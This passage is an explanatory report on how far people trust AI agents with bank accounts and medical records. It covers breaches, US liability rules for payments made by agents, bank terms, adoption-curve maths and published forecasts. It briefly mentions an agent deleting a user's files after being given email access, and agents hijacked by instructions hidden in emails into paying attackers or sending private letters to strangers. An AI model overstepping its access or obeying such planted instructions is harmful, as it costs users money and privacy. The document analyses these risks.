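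Leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends, whereas customers of the retailer Target could easily shop elsewhere. In December 2013, Target announced that thieves had stolen card data from tens of millions of customers. Its sales weakened for the rest of the Christmas season, despite a discount to win shoppers back. By the following Christmas, sales were growing again. The breach probably reduced Target's sales for some months, but sales also depend on prices, weather and competitors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

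The genetic testing company 23andMe held data that no customer could replace. In 2023, attackers got into some accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature for finding relatives to collect information about millions of other customers. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, but it had been struggling to make money before the breach because most people need only one DNA test. Many customers also asked it to delete their data. These requests are better evidence of lost trust than the bankruptcy, although many came from people who feared the next owner rather than another attack.

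These cases fit the earlier evidence from online shopping, where strong worry about privacy rose 14 points after the 2007 breaches but use did not fall. None of the comparisons follows the same customers before and after a breach, so they can't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who left. They do suggest that use falls more when people can easily switch.

Disconnecting an AI agent from a bank account takes a minute, but a person who has spent a year teaching it her preferences may not want to start again with another. Regulators or banks can also stop customers from using a service, whatever they think of it, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis.

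### AI incidents and the trackers

In the summer of 2025, private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, including the kind of confessions people make to a chatbot because they think no human will read them. Users had created links to share their chats and selected an option that let search engines find them, apparently without always understanding what it did. Nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems. The company removed the search option.

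Trust rose in one poll over that period and fell in another. Morning Consult's average for AI brands was higher in October 2025 than in January, so any damage was too small or too brief to show. Gallup's measure fell between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but other events that year could explain the drop.

In 2026, agents began to cause a different kind of harm. In a widely shared account described by Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said she gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac. Her experience shows that even people who work in AI can give an agent more power than they intend. It is not evidence of how the public reacted, and the millions of people who set up Muse that autumn may never have heard of it.

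Polls would probably miss the effect of such a story even if it were large. A change between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If a fifth of adults heard about an incident and nobody else changed their mind, trust among those who heard would have to fall by 22 points to lower overall trust by that much. None of the trackers described earlier can separate the effect of one AI incident from other news.

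Conversations can also pass to another company without a leak. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, an AI companion service, led to a dispute in 2026 over whether it could sell its users' chats. As at 23andMe, people had trusted one company with intimate data and could not know who would hold it next.

### How a limit on losses replaces trust

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit how much Americans can lose when someone moves money from their bank account without permission. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains the limits for a lost or stolen debit card.

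| When the customer tells her bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is gone | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before she tells the bank |

Suppose a woman learns on Monday that a thief has taken her card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she calls her bank on Friday. The bank can hold her responsible for $500, made up of $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, if it shows an earlier call would have prevented the second. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she would owe only $150, because her share of the losses in the first two days can't exceed $50.

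Carelessness does not raise these limits. A customer who writes her PIN on her card has the same protection as one who memorizes it, and her contract with the bank cannot make her pay more for an unauthorized transfer. For credit cards, a separate rule, Regulation Z, caps her loss at $50, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard usually reduce it to zero.

A cap on losses can make a service worth using even if its user barely trusts it. Suppose an agent's help is worth $10 a month to her, and she fears that it will send $5,000 to the wrong person. If she had to bear the whole loss, the chance of that mistake would have to be below 1 in 500 a month for the help to be worth the risk. If her loss were capped at $50, she would break even at a chance of 1 in 5. A mistake would still take up her time and worry her, so her real threshold would be lower than 1 in 5, but the cap would help her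 far more than a modest improvement in the agent.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) argues that this protection gave Americans the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. Kelvin Chen, the lobby group's head of policy, said in a press release that "clear rules of the road gave consumers confidence". This is plausible, since many people shopped online while they were still worried about card fraud. But the limits applied to everyone, so we can't compare them with a similar group who lacked protection. The polls in which people asked for refund guarantees before trusting an AI with money offer some support for the claim.

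### When the agent has the password

The limits apply only to unauthorized payments, and a payment by a customer's own AI agent may not count as one. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone her card or login has generally authorized the payments that person makes, even those she did not want. If she lends a friend her debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, the bank does not have to refund her. The same rule may apply when she gives her card or login to an AI agent.

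The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers it largely settled that a customer who hands over her credentials bears the consequences, whether she gives them to a human or an AI. But the Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether connecting an agent counts as handing over a card or password, and also asks what happens if an attacker takes control of the agent.

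Credit cards probably offer more protection than bank transfers. Regulation Z treats a charge as authorized if the person who made it had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it look as if that person was allowed to use the card. A charge could therefore count as authorized even if an AI agent exceeded its instructions in making it. But the cardholder can still dispute a purchase if she did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed. According to Goodwin, the shop usually bears the loss in practice.

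| What happened | Payment from a bank account | Payment by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card | Loss capped | Loss capped |
| An authorized agent buys the wrong thing | Customer probably pays | Customer may be able to dispute the purchase |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to stop it | Unauthorized, so loss capped | Probably unauthorized |
| An attacker takes control of the agent | Unclear | Unclear |

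An attack on an agent is hard to classify because the customer authorized the agent but not the attacker. Regulation E protects people when a thief obtains their card or login by fraud or robbery. A customer could argue that this protection applies when an attacker steals her password from an agent. Her argument would be weaker if the agent used its own access to follow instructions that the attacker had hidden in an email.

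The customer might instead seek compensation from the company that made the agent, but the law on this is even less certain. In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a flight that meets every condition its user set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she obviously wanted a connection she could make, and the company could reply that she never asked for one. A court would have to consider what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Few people would go to court over a $400 ticket, and many online services require arbitration and bar customers from suing as a group.

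### What banks and regulators say now

Banks have begun to settle the question of who pays in their own favor. From November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by" the customer, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal puts the number of digital customers affected at about 70 million.

Citi's new terms make customers responsible for everything an AI agent does after they give it access, even if someone hacks it (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms. The banks may be trying to avoid losses they cannot control, but they also have a commercial motive, because several are building their own AI assistants (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*) and customers who fear outside agents may prefer the bank's.

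These terms may not be enforceable, because a bank cannot use a contract to take away Regulation E's protection for unauthorized transfers. If a court decides that a hacked agent's payments are unauthorized, Citi would have to apply the legal limits whatever its terms say. The customer would have little protection if the court decides the payments are authorized, even without the new terms. The wording could still discourage people from asking for a refund.

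Federal regulators have so far given little guidance on AI agents. The banking agencies left agents out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general asked Congress to address them (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). That may be changing, as regulators were reportedly examining in December whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair to customers (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

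There is no agreement on who should pay. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said the AI provider should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. In a survey of fraud and risk leaders by the security company Darwinium, 39% held the AI provider responsible, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Lawyers expect the dispute to reach the courts (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

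People's willingness to let agents make payments could therefore change suddenly. A ruling that banks must refund agents' mistakes would immediately reduce customers' risk, even if the agents had not improved. It could also lead banks to block more agents, which might make them harder to use even as more people became willing to use them.

### What protects a Muse shopper

People who shop with Muse through Link, Stripe's payment service, have some protection, but most of it covers problems with the goods rather than with the agent. On eligible purchases, it covers damaged or lost items, price drops, free returns and a return guarantee (Meta). A free return may fix the mistake if Muse buys the wrong shoes, but it would probably not help with a nonrefundable flight.

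The protection is also less certain than a legal right. It comes from insurance that Stripe arranges for US residents, with time limits and caps on the amount and number of claims. Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), Stripe can end the program at any time and owes the shopper nothing if the insurer refuses to pay.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) makes users responsible for their agents' purchases, even those that result from bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions, unless a technical failure by Stripe caused them. Link's protection doesn't treat purchases resulting from an agent's mistakes as unauthorized, and Stripe decides on refunds case by case. A shopper who hears that Link "protects" Muse purchases could easily expect more protection than this.

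Single-use cards prevent a different harm, the reuse of card numbers stolen from shops. At shops that do not accept Link, Muse pays with a virtual card that works only for the purchase its user has approved, according to Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that do accept Link, Muse uses the payment method saved in Link, without access to its details. The user approves the total first in both cases, but neither method protects her if she approves a bad purchase.

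Encryption protects a user's data but not her money. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, it promised to release a version later that year that would encrypt everything on a user's virtual machine, including her conversations, with a key that only she holds. Meta could not read her data, and a thief who copied the encrypted files would need her key to read them.

| Protection | Harm it covers | Harm it leaves |
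|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on losses | A thief's payments | Probably most payments by an agent the customer authorized |
| Link's purchase protection | Damaged or lost goods, price drops and returns | Bank transfers and leaked data |
| Single-use card | Reuse of a stolen card number | A bad purchase that the user approved |
| User-held encryption key | Meta or a thief reading stored data | Data that the agent sends to someone else |

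The last gap matters because an agent has to read data to work with it. If hidden instructions in an email cause Muse to send a medical letter to a stranger, the user's key has already unlocked the letter. Only a separate check on what the agent sends, such as Meta's Sentinel program, could stop the letter from going out.

### Money can come back, but secrets cannot

Most protections for AI agents' users concern money because money is easy to replace. A court may award compensation to a man whose family has read what he told a chatbot about his marriage, but money can't make the information private again. A leak of genetic data affects even more people, because the data also reveal information about relatives who never agreed to share anything.

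Financial records partly belong in this category too. If an agent with read-only access leaks a woman's transactions, she may lose no money, but a stranger could learn where she lives, what she earns and which clinic she visits. Disconnecting the agent would not undo the leak. Under Stripe's terms, a disconnected agent keeps the data it has already received, and Stripe is not responsible for what the agent does with that data.

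Read-only access is therefore safer than payment access for a person's savings, but not necessarily for her privacy. People may underestimate the difference because a wrong payment appears on a bank statement, whereas a leak may go undiscovered for years or forever. Many people could connect their records without apparent trouble and then lose confidence all at once after a public leak.

Users will probably let agents make small credit card purchases, with their approval, before they let them handle money in other ways. The user can see what she is buying, a single-use card or spending limit caps the loss, and she may be able to return the goods or dispute the charge. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse. In the polls, more Americans were comfortable with an agent completing a purchase than were willing to share financial information with one, although the questions were too different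 for an exact comparison.

People are likely to wait much longer before letting an AI agent transfer money from their bank account without their approval, because they may have to bear the whole loss if it makes a mistake. A bank could shorten that wait by promising to refund mistakes made by its own agent, which it can monitor more easily than another company's.

Refunds cannot do the same for medical records, because nothing can undo a disclosure. A person deciding whether to connect them has to rely on the company's security, its future owners and the agent's discretion. Medical access could still spread quickly, since most Americans already view their records online and someone who is ill may accept the risk in return for help. How quickly it spreads will depend more on how useful the agent is and who runs it than on who pays when something goes wrong.

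## Adoption curves and why early data do not fix a date

Few people use a new product at first. Growth speeds up as users tell their friends, then slows once most of the people who will ever want the product have it. Plotted over time, the share using it forms an S-shaped adoption curve. Forecasters often fit such a curve to a product's first few years and read off the date when half the public will use it. This doesn't yet work for AI agents with access to sensitive data, because the same early figures fit curves that level off at very different shares of the public. People can also stop trusting an agent, which the standard curves do not allow for.

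### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here y is the share of adults using the product after t years, and M is the ceiling, the highest share the curve will reach. The number a sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is when use reaches half the ceiling. Early growth is nearly exponential, and it slows as fewer potential users remain.

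The logistic curve gives no reason for anyone to be the first user. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, supplied one. In his model, the yearly chance that a remaining non-user adopts is p + qF. The number p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or a doctor's recommendation, q stands for imitation of existing users, and F is the share of eventual adopters who already use the product. Since 1 − F of them remain, F grows at a rate of (p + qF)(1 − F) a year. Starting from zero users, this gives

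F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting F to ½ and solving for t gives the time by which half of eventual adopters will have the product, t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q). Averages from studies of past products are about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which make t equal to ln(14.67) / 0.41, or about 6.5 years. With the same values, 4% of eventual adopters have the product after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five and 81% after ten.

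Half of eventual adopters may be far fewer than half of adults. If only 40% of adults will ever connect a bank account to an agent, 20% of adults will have done so at the 6.5-year mark, and a majority never will.

Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, such as household appliances. It predicted the timing and size of the sales peaks well, but forecasting sales of a newly launched product is much harder.

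### Same data, two ceilings

Suppose that 2% of adults let an agent read their bank account in one year, 3.8% do the next year and 7% the year after. A forecaster wants to know when the share will reach 50%. To test whether a logistic curve with a given ceiling fits these figures, she can rearrange the formula:

ln(y / (M − y)) = a(t − t₀)

If the ceiling M is right, the left side rises by the same amount, a, each year. The test goes as follows:

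1. With a ceiling of 30%, the left side is −2.64, −1.93 and −1.19. It rises by 0.71 and then 0.74, which is nearly constant.
2. With a ceiling of 90%, it is −3.78, −3.12 and −2.47. It rises by 0.66 and then 0.65, also nearly constant.
3. The best straight line through each set gives the curves y = 30 / (1 + 14.1e^(−0.725t)) and y = 90 / (1 + 43.9e^(−0.656t)), where t is the number of years since the first observation.

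| Years since first observation | Observed | Curve with 30% ceiling | Curve with 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.99% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.83% | 3.78% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 6.96% | 7.02% |
| 3 | | 11.5% | 12.6% |
| 4 | | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| 6 | | 25.4% | 48.5% |
| 10 | | 29.7% | 84.7% |

Both curves pass within 0.1 percentage points of every observation. The curve with the 90% ceiling reaches 50% when 43.9e^(−0.656t) = 0.8, so t = ln(43.9 / 0.8) / 0.656, or 6.1 years after the first observation. The curve with the 30% ceiling never reaches 50%.

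No ordinary poll could distinguish between the curves at this stage. When 7% of a random sample of 1,000 say yes, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, many times the gap between the curves. Another year of data would hardly help, because the gap would then be only 1.1 points. The year after, the gap would be 4.6 points, which a poll of that size could probably detect.

The forecaster might instead fit the one logistic curve that passes exactly through all three figures. It has a ceiling of about 54% and reaches 50% almost nine years after the first observation. But if the middle figure were 3.9% instead of 3.8%, the ceiling would be 23%, and the curve would never reach 50%. If it were 3.7%, no logistic curve would fit exactly, because use would have grown by 85% in one year and 89% in the next, and percentage growth on a logistic curve always slows. A change of a tenth of a point in one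 early reading can therefore determine whether the forecast stays below 50% or has no upper limit.

### How wrong the fitted ceilings tend to be

The same problem occurs with data from real products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that when researchers estimate the adoption ceiling from the data, the estimate is often close to the last observed figure. The fitted curve then shows adoption as nearly complete at the point where the data end.

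One study refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the observed share of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimate of q, the imitation coefficient, fell by about 10%. The study found much the same drift in data simulated from a Bass curve, where the model was correct by construction. With realistic amounts of data and noise, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high.

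An error of that size can leave a forecast with no date for majority adoption. If 60% of adults will eventually connect a medical record, an estimate 20% too low puts the ceiling at 48%, and a forecast based on it would wrongly predict that a majority never will.

Forecasters also cannot correct the bias by raising every estimate by a fifth, because its size depends on how noisy the data are, how many observations there are and how far use still is from its true ceiling, which they don't know. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on the skew of the curve. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to make the model more flexible, the estimates became less stable.

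Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. In the example above, 7% is less than a quarter of the way to a ceiling of 30% and less than a tenth of the way to one of 90%. By this rule, someone forecasting when half of adults will use a service with a 60% ceiling would have to wait until 30% already did.

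Theodore Modis, a defender of S-curves, accepts that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. To correct for this, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and usually keeps the one with the highest ceiling, as he describes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He reasonably considers that within the expected error, but an error that large would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting when a majority of people will trust AI agents with sensitive personal data.

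Modis also argues that an S-curve holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred while the data were collected. Competitors' new products, for example, do not invalidate a forecast if competitors launched products throughout that period. This condition is reasonable, but agents with account access barely meet it. Their record covers only a few months, which included neither a mass theft through agents nor a court ruling on who pays when an agent is hijacked. Either could happen before use reaches 50%, and a curve fitted to 2026 data would not account for its effect.

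### Setting the ceiling from outside

Forecasters can get around this problem by estimating the ceiling from something other than adoption data. In *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on marketing, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn recommend setting the ceiling from a survey of people's long-term intentions and using early sales to fit only p and q. If a product has no sales yet, forecasters can borrow p and q from a similar one, though Lilien and colleagues warn that the available examples are mostly successes.

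For AI agents, the uncertainty is therefore in which poll figure to use as the ceiling. From the Consumer Reports survey alone, it could be the 24% who were comfortable with an agent buying routine products without approval, or the roughly 75% who did not rule out ever being comfortable with agents making financial decisions.

With the average values of p and q, one in ten adults would allow payments without approval about 5.8 years after launch if the ceiling is 24%, and after about 2.8 years if it is 75%. With the lower ceiling, adoption would never reach half of adults. Forecasts of modest shares are therefore less sensitive to the ceiling than forecasts of a majority, but they still depend on p and q. The average values come largely from household goods and may be quite wrong for software that spends money.

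### When users can leave

Bass's model counts first purchases, so the total can only rise. That works for refrigerators, but people can disconnect a bank account from an AI agent, and trust can fall, as it did in Gallup's 2026 survey. People can also keep using the agent and withdraw only its permission to pay, which a model that divides people into users and non-users cannot represent.

A simple change allows for exit. Suppose that users leave at a rate of δ a year and rejoin the people who might adopt. Then

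yearly change in F = (p + qF)(1 − F) − δF

F now means the share of potential users who are using the agent at the moment. It stops changing when as many people join as leave, so that (p + qF)(1 − F) = δF. Solving this for F gives the steady share:

F* = [q − p − δ + √((q − p − δ)² + 4pq)] / 2q

The table uses p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 again and supposes that 80% of adults are potential users.

| Yearly exit rate (δ) | Steady share of potential users | Steady share of adults |
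|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 28% |

If the exit rate is above about 0.16, the share of adults using agents never settles above half, even though 80% are willing to try them. Better products could raise the steady share by keeping users longer, without persuading anyone new to sign up.

The model also shows how long a scandal could reduce use. Suppose use has settled at 54% of potential users, with an exit rate of 0.2, when a public leak leads a third of current users to disconnect at once, cutting the share to 36%. Even if everyone forgives the company immediately and the old rates resume, use takes more than six years to return to 50%. Recovery would be slower if people who had left were harder to recruit than people who had never joined.

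The Bass model also makes the doubtful assumption that every user attracts others, which it represents with a positive imitation coefficient, q. Lilien and colleagues point to extensions that include negative word of mouth, and forecasts for agents may need one. A woman who hears from her brother that an agent emptied his account is less likely to adopt the product.

No one has published how quickly people stop using agents with account access, and data on chatbot subscriptions are a weak substitute. In *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, Illingworth (2026) cites PNC Bank's finding, from its card data, that about 2% of US households pay for generative AI and that the average subscription lasts seven months. If subscribers left at a steady rate, more than four in five would be gone within a year. But many may have switched to a competitor or a free plan, and the average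 would be too low if it included recent subscriptions still running. Even so, the figure suggests that counting everyone who has ever signed up would greatly overstate the number of current users.

### The speed of generative AI

The case for expecting rapid change rests largely on how fast chatbots spread. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) repeatedly surveyed working-age Americans and compared the adoption of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet, starting from each technology's first mass-market product. Generative AI spread faster at work than personal computers did. Its overall use, at work or elsewhere, outpaced both computers and the internet by an even wider margin.

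Nearly 40% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, according to early results reported by the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and computers had reached 20% after three. The researchers' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, apparently after a revision, and 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026. Their latest update, in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, puts use at 60.8% in August 2026.

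The one-point dip is too small to mean much. The tracker combines nine surveys with over 40,000 respondents in total, or about 4,500 each, so a change between two of them has a margin of error of about two points. Use at work also dipped in late 2024, from 33.3% to 31.0%, and then recovered, according to the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Even so, a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the overall series in August might well have concluded that adoption was near its ceiling.

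The comparison with older technologies describes adoption fairly, but much of the difference has little to do with trust, because most people already owned a device that could run ChatGPT. The survey is also online and excludes people over 64.

The apparent speed of adoption also depends on how adoption is defined. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) describes a Computer & Communications Industry Association study that counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos on much heavier use.

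| What counts as adoption | Latest US share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever used generative AI | 75% of adults | Wham |
| Uses it for any purpose | 60.8% of adults aged 18–64 | Harvard University |
| Uses AI at least six days a week | 19% of adults | Edelman |
| Pays for a subscription | About 2% of households | Illingworth |

These shares also grow at different speeds. Near-daily use rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, while the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at all barely moved. For surveys of use at work, even the direction is in dispute. One recent series shows a decline and two show continued growth, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

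In August, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it was in use for only 5.3% of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, because workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers do. Even people doing very similar work, with the same technology on the market, differ in whether they use it.

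### From chatbots to higher access levels

According to the newsletter Forward Future, agents have spread more slowly than chatbots partly because users have to connect accounts, grant permissions and check results instead of just opening a browser and typing. People can also test a chatbot with a question about pasta and lose nothing if the answer is bad, but they have no equally harmless way to find out whether an agent can be trusted with a mortgage payment.

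Imitation is probably weaker too. People show each other what a chatbot wrote, but few will mention that an agent reads their psychiatric notes. Users are also more likely to talk about an agent that paid the wrong person than one that paid the bills correctly. Both tendencies would lower q for the higher access levels. Outside influence may be weaker as well, since some banks now warn their customers against agents that other companies advertise.

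Each access level also draws mostly on people who have accepted the one below. Suppose that 60% of adults use a chatbot, half of those connect an account, half of those let the agent act with approval, and a fifth of those let it act without approval. The shares of all adults are then 60%, 30%, 15% and 3%. If chatbot use rose to 80% and nothing else changed, the last share would rise to 4%. The real proportions are unknown, but more chatbot users would add few people at the highest access level unless users also became more willing to move up.

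Adoption could also happen suddenly. Muse's first six weeks show how quickly a large company can reach millions of people, and Forward Future suggests that most people may never decide to use an agent, but will use products that contain one. If a large bank's app had an agent that paid bills by default, observed use could jump by millions of people in a week. Adoption would then follow a step rather than an S-curve, and no curve fitted to earlier years would have predicted it.

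## Forecasts already made, and how to make one

Executives, consultants and expert panels have published dates for events related to public trust in AI agents, such as the year when billions of people will have one. Most of those dates are still in the future, but the few forecasts that can be scored suggest that experts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow and overestimated how fast people would start using it at work. A forecaster can still give a useful answer, but it has to include a range of dates and some probability that the event never happens.

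### Predictions from people with something to sell

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known prediction on July 29, 2026, when an analyst asked whether ordinary consumers were about to start using AI for more than search. According to Meta's transcript (2026), he thought it "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent "five years from now, for example", "or whatever period of time you want". Headlines mentioned only the five years, but the second phrase removes the deadline, so strictly speaking he can't be proved wrong by any particular date.

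Zuckerberg made his prediction to investors in Meta, which planned to spend at least $130 billion that year, mostly before it had a consumer agent to sell. Meta's free cash flow had just fallen by 91%. Stanciuc (2026) calls the prediction a business plan in *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*. Muse, launched two months later, was the first product to make the prediction testable, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

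If "billions" means at least two billion and the deadline is July 2031, Muse would have to reach 200 times the 10 million users it had by October, doubling about every seven and a half months. Other companies' agents would count too, and Meta could add millions of users at once by putting an agent in WhatsApp. But people can have an agent without connecting a bank account or medical record to it, so the prediction could come true even if they don't much trust agents with that data.

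Consulting and advertising firms have made more precise forecasts, mostly about shopping. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* is for banks and other financial firms, which buy its research. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and Gartner's *Marketing Predictions for 2026* are for retailers and marketers. Communicate Online describes forecasts from other marketing businesses, covering Publicis Sapient in *AI agents are quietly reshaping how consumers shop* and WARC and PHD in *AI agents to influence $3.35 trillion in consumer spending by 2030*.

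| Forecaster | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Over half of under-50s who seek financial advice turn to generative AI | End of 2026 |
| Bain | Agents account for 15% to 25% of US online sales | 2030 |
| Gartner | Generative AI shopping tools account for under 10% of online sales, "due to limited adoption" | 2030 |
| Publicis Sapient | Shopping through agents becomes mainstream | Within two or three years |
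| WARC and PHD | Agents influence $3.35 trillion of consumer spending | 2030 |

Bain and Gartner can't both be right if they are forecasting the same kind of purchase. Gartner's forecast is more surprising because a firm that advises marketers on AI has little to gain from predicting that shoppers won't use it.

Forrester's deadline is weeks away, but scoring the prediction will require a survey of people under 50 who looked for financial advice in 2026 and a decision about whether one question to ChatGPT counts as "turning to" it. Forrester also predicted that in 2026 human visits to financial firms' websites would fall by 20% and nearly half of the largest banks would use agents for back-office work. Neither result would show whether customers trust an agent with their data.

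The last two predictions in the table may be impossible to score. An agent could "influence" a purchase by comparing two mortgages the buyer had already found. Publicis Sapient supports its date by claiming that internet shopping took about 20 years to become mainstream and mobile shopping took eight. Half of US adults had bought something online within 12 years of the first sales, so the 20-year figure depends on what "mainstream" means.

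### Forecasts that have come due

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher with no product at stake, complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that people make confident claims about AI that are too vague to refute. He wrote about 30 questions and asked readers to answer each with a probability or with a range they were 90% sure of. One question is whether people will regularly believe an AI system's answer, even when it seems unreasonable, because they assume the system "knows best".

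Someone copied this question to Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, and added yearly deadlines. In *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, bettors first put the chance at 28% for January 2026 and 73% for January 2030, then later moved to 22% and 80%. The 2026 deadline has passed without a published result, and the person running the market planned to decide mostly on "vibes".

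Polls suggest that the answer for January 2026 was no. In the spring before that deadline and the spring after it, only about a fifth of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI's information most of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 28% for something that didn't happen scores 0.28², or 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. That is a good result, but it comes from one question on which about five people had bet.

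The Forecasting Research Institute runs a far larger exercise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts by 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, and also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions concern reliance on AI. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% to do so by 2040. Such conversations are among the most private data people have, but people can have them without using an agent that can act for them.

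Two of the panel's forecasts can already be roughly scored. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026, a year after the panel's results came out, an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

The other forecast was about AI use at work. Experts expected AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* The institute had shown them an estimate of 2% for late 2024, so they expected the share to double in about a year. Researchers later revised that estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. By August 2026, the share was 5.3%.

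The experts' forecast for 2025 was therefore probably close, but partly by luck, because use had started higher and grown more slowly than they thought. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 10% by the end of 2030, which is what the median member of the public predicted. The 2024 figure is too uncertain to show that the public was right, but use would now have to grow much faster than it has to reach the experts' 18%.

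### Does capability or human change set the pace?

People who expect agents to spread quickly argue that better and cheaper products will attract users. Zuckerberg told analysts that programmers adopted agents first because they were willing to put in the work to set them up, and that other people will follow when an agent can "just work". Chatbots are the best evidence for this view, since most working-age Americans were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. Prices have also fallen quickly. For example, ChatGPT's bank connection moved from OpenAI's expensive Pro plan to its free plan within months.

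Bain adds that getting into a stranger's car or sleeping in a stranger's home once seemed unthinkable but became routine. These examples show how quickly habits can change, but Bain chose them because they succeeded. Google could have made a similar argument for Google Health in 2008, and that service later shut down.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast those abilities transform society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers redesign them. They also cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

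Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and people's decisions to adopt those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. Faster invention therefore need not mean faster adoption, and they expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades. The panel's two scored forecasts fit this view well. Within about a year, AI did something that many experts thought it might not do before 2040, while its share of working hours rose by about a percentage point.

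But their argument is about whole economies, and some uses of agents need hardly any organizational change. People can connect a bank account to an agent in a minute if their bank allows read-only access. Letting the agent pay bills is harder, because banks have to permit it and a court may have to decide who bears the losses. The slower view is therefore more convincing for payments than for reading data.

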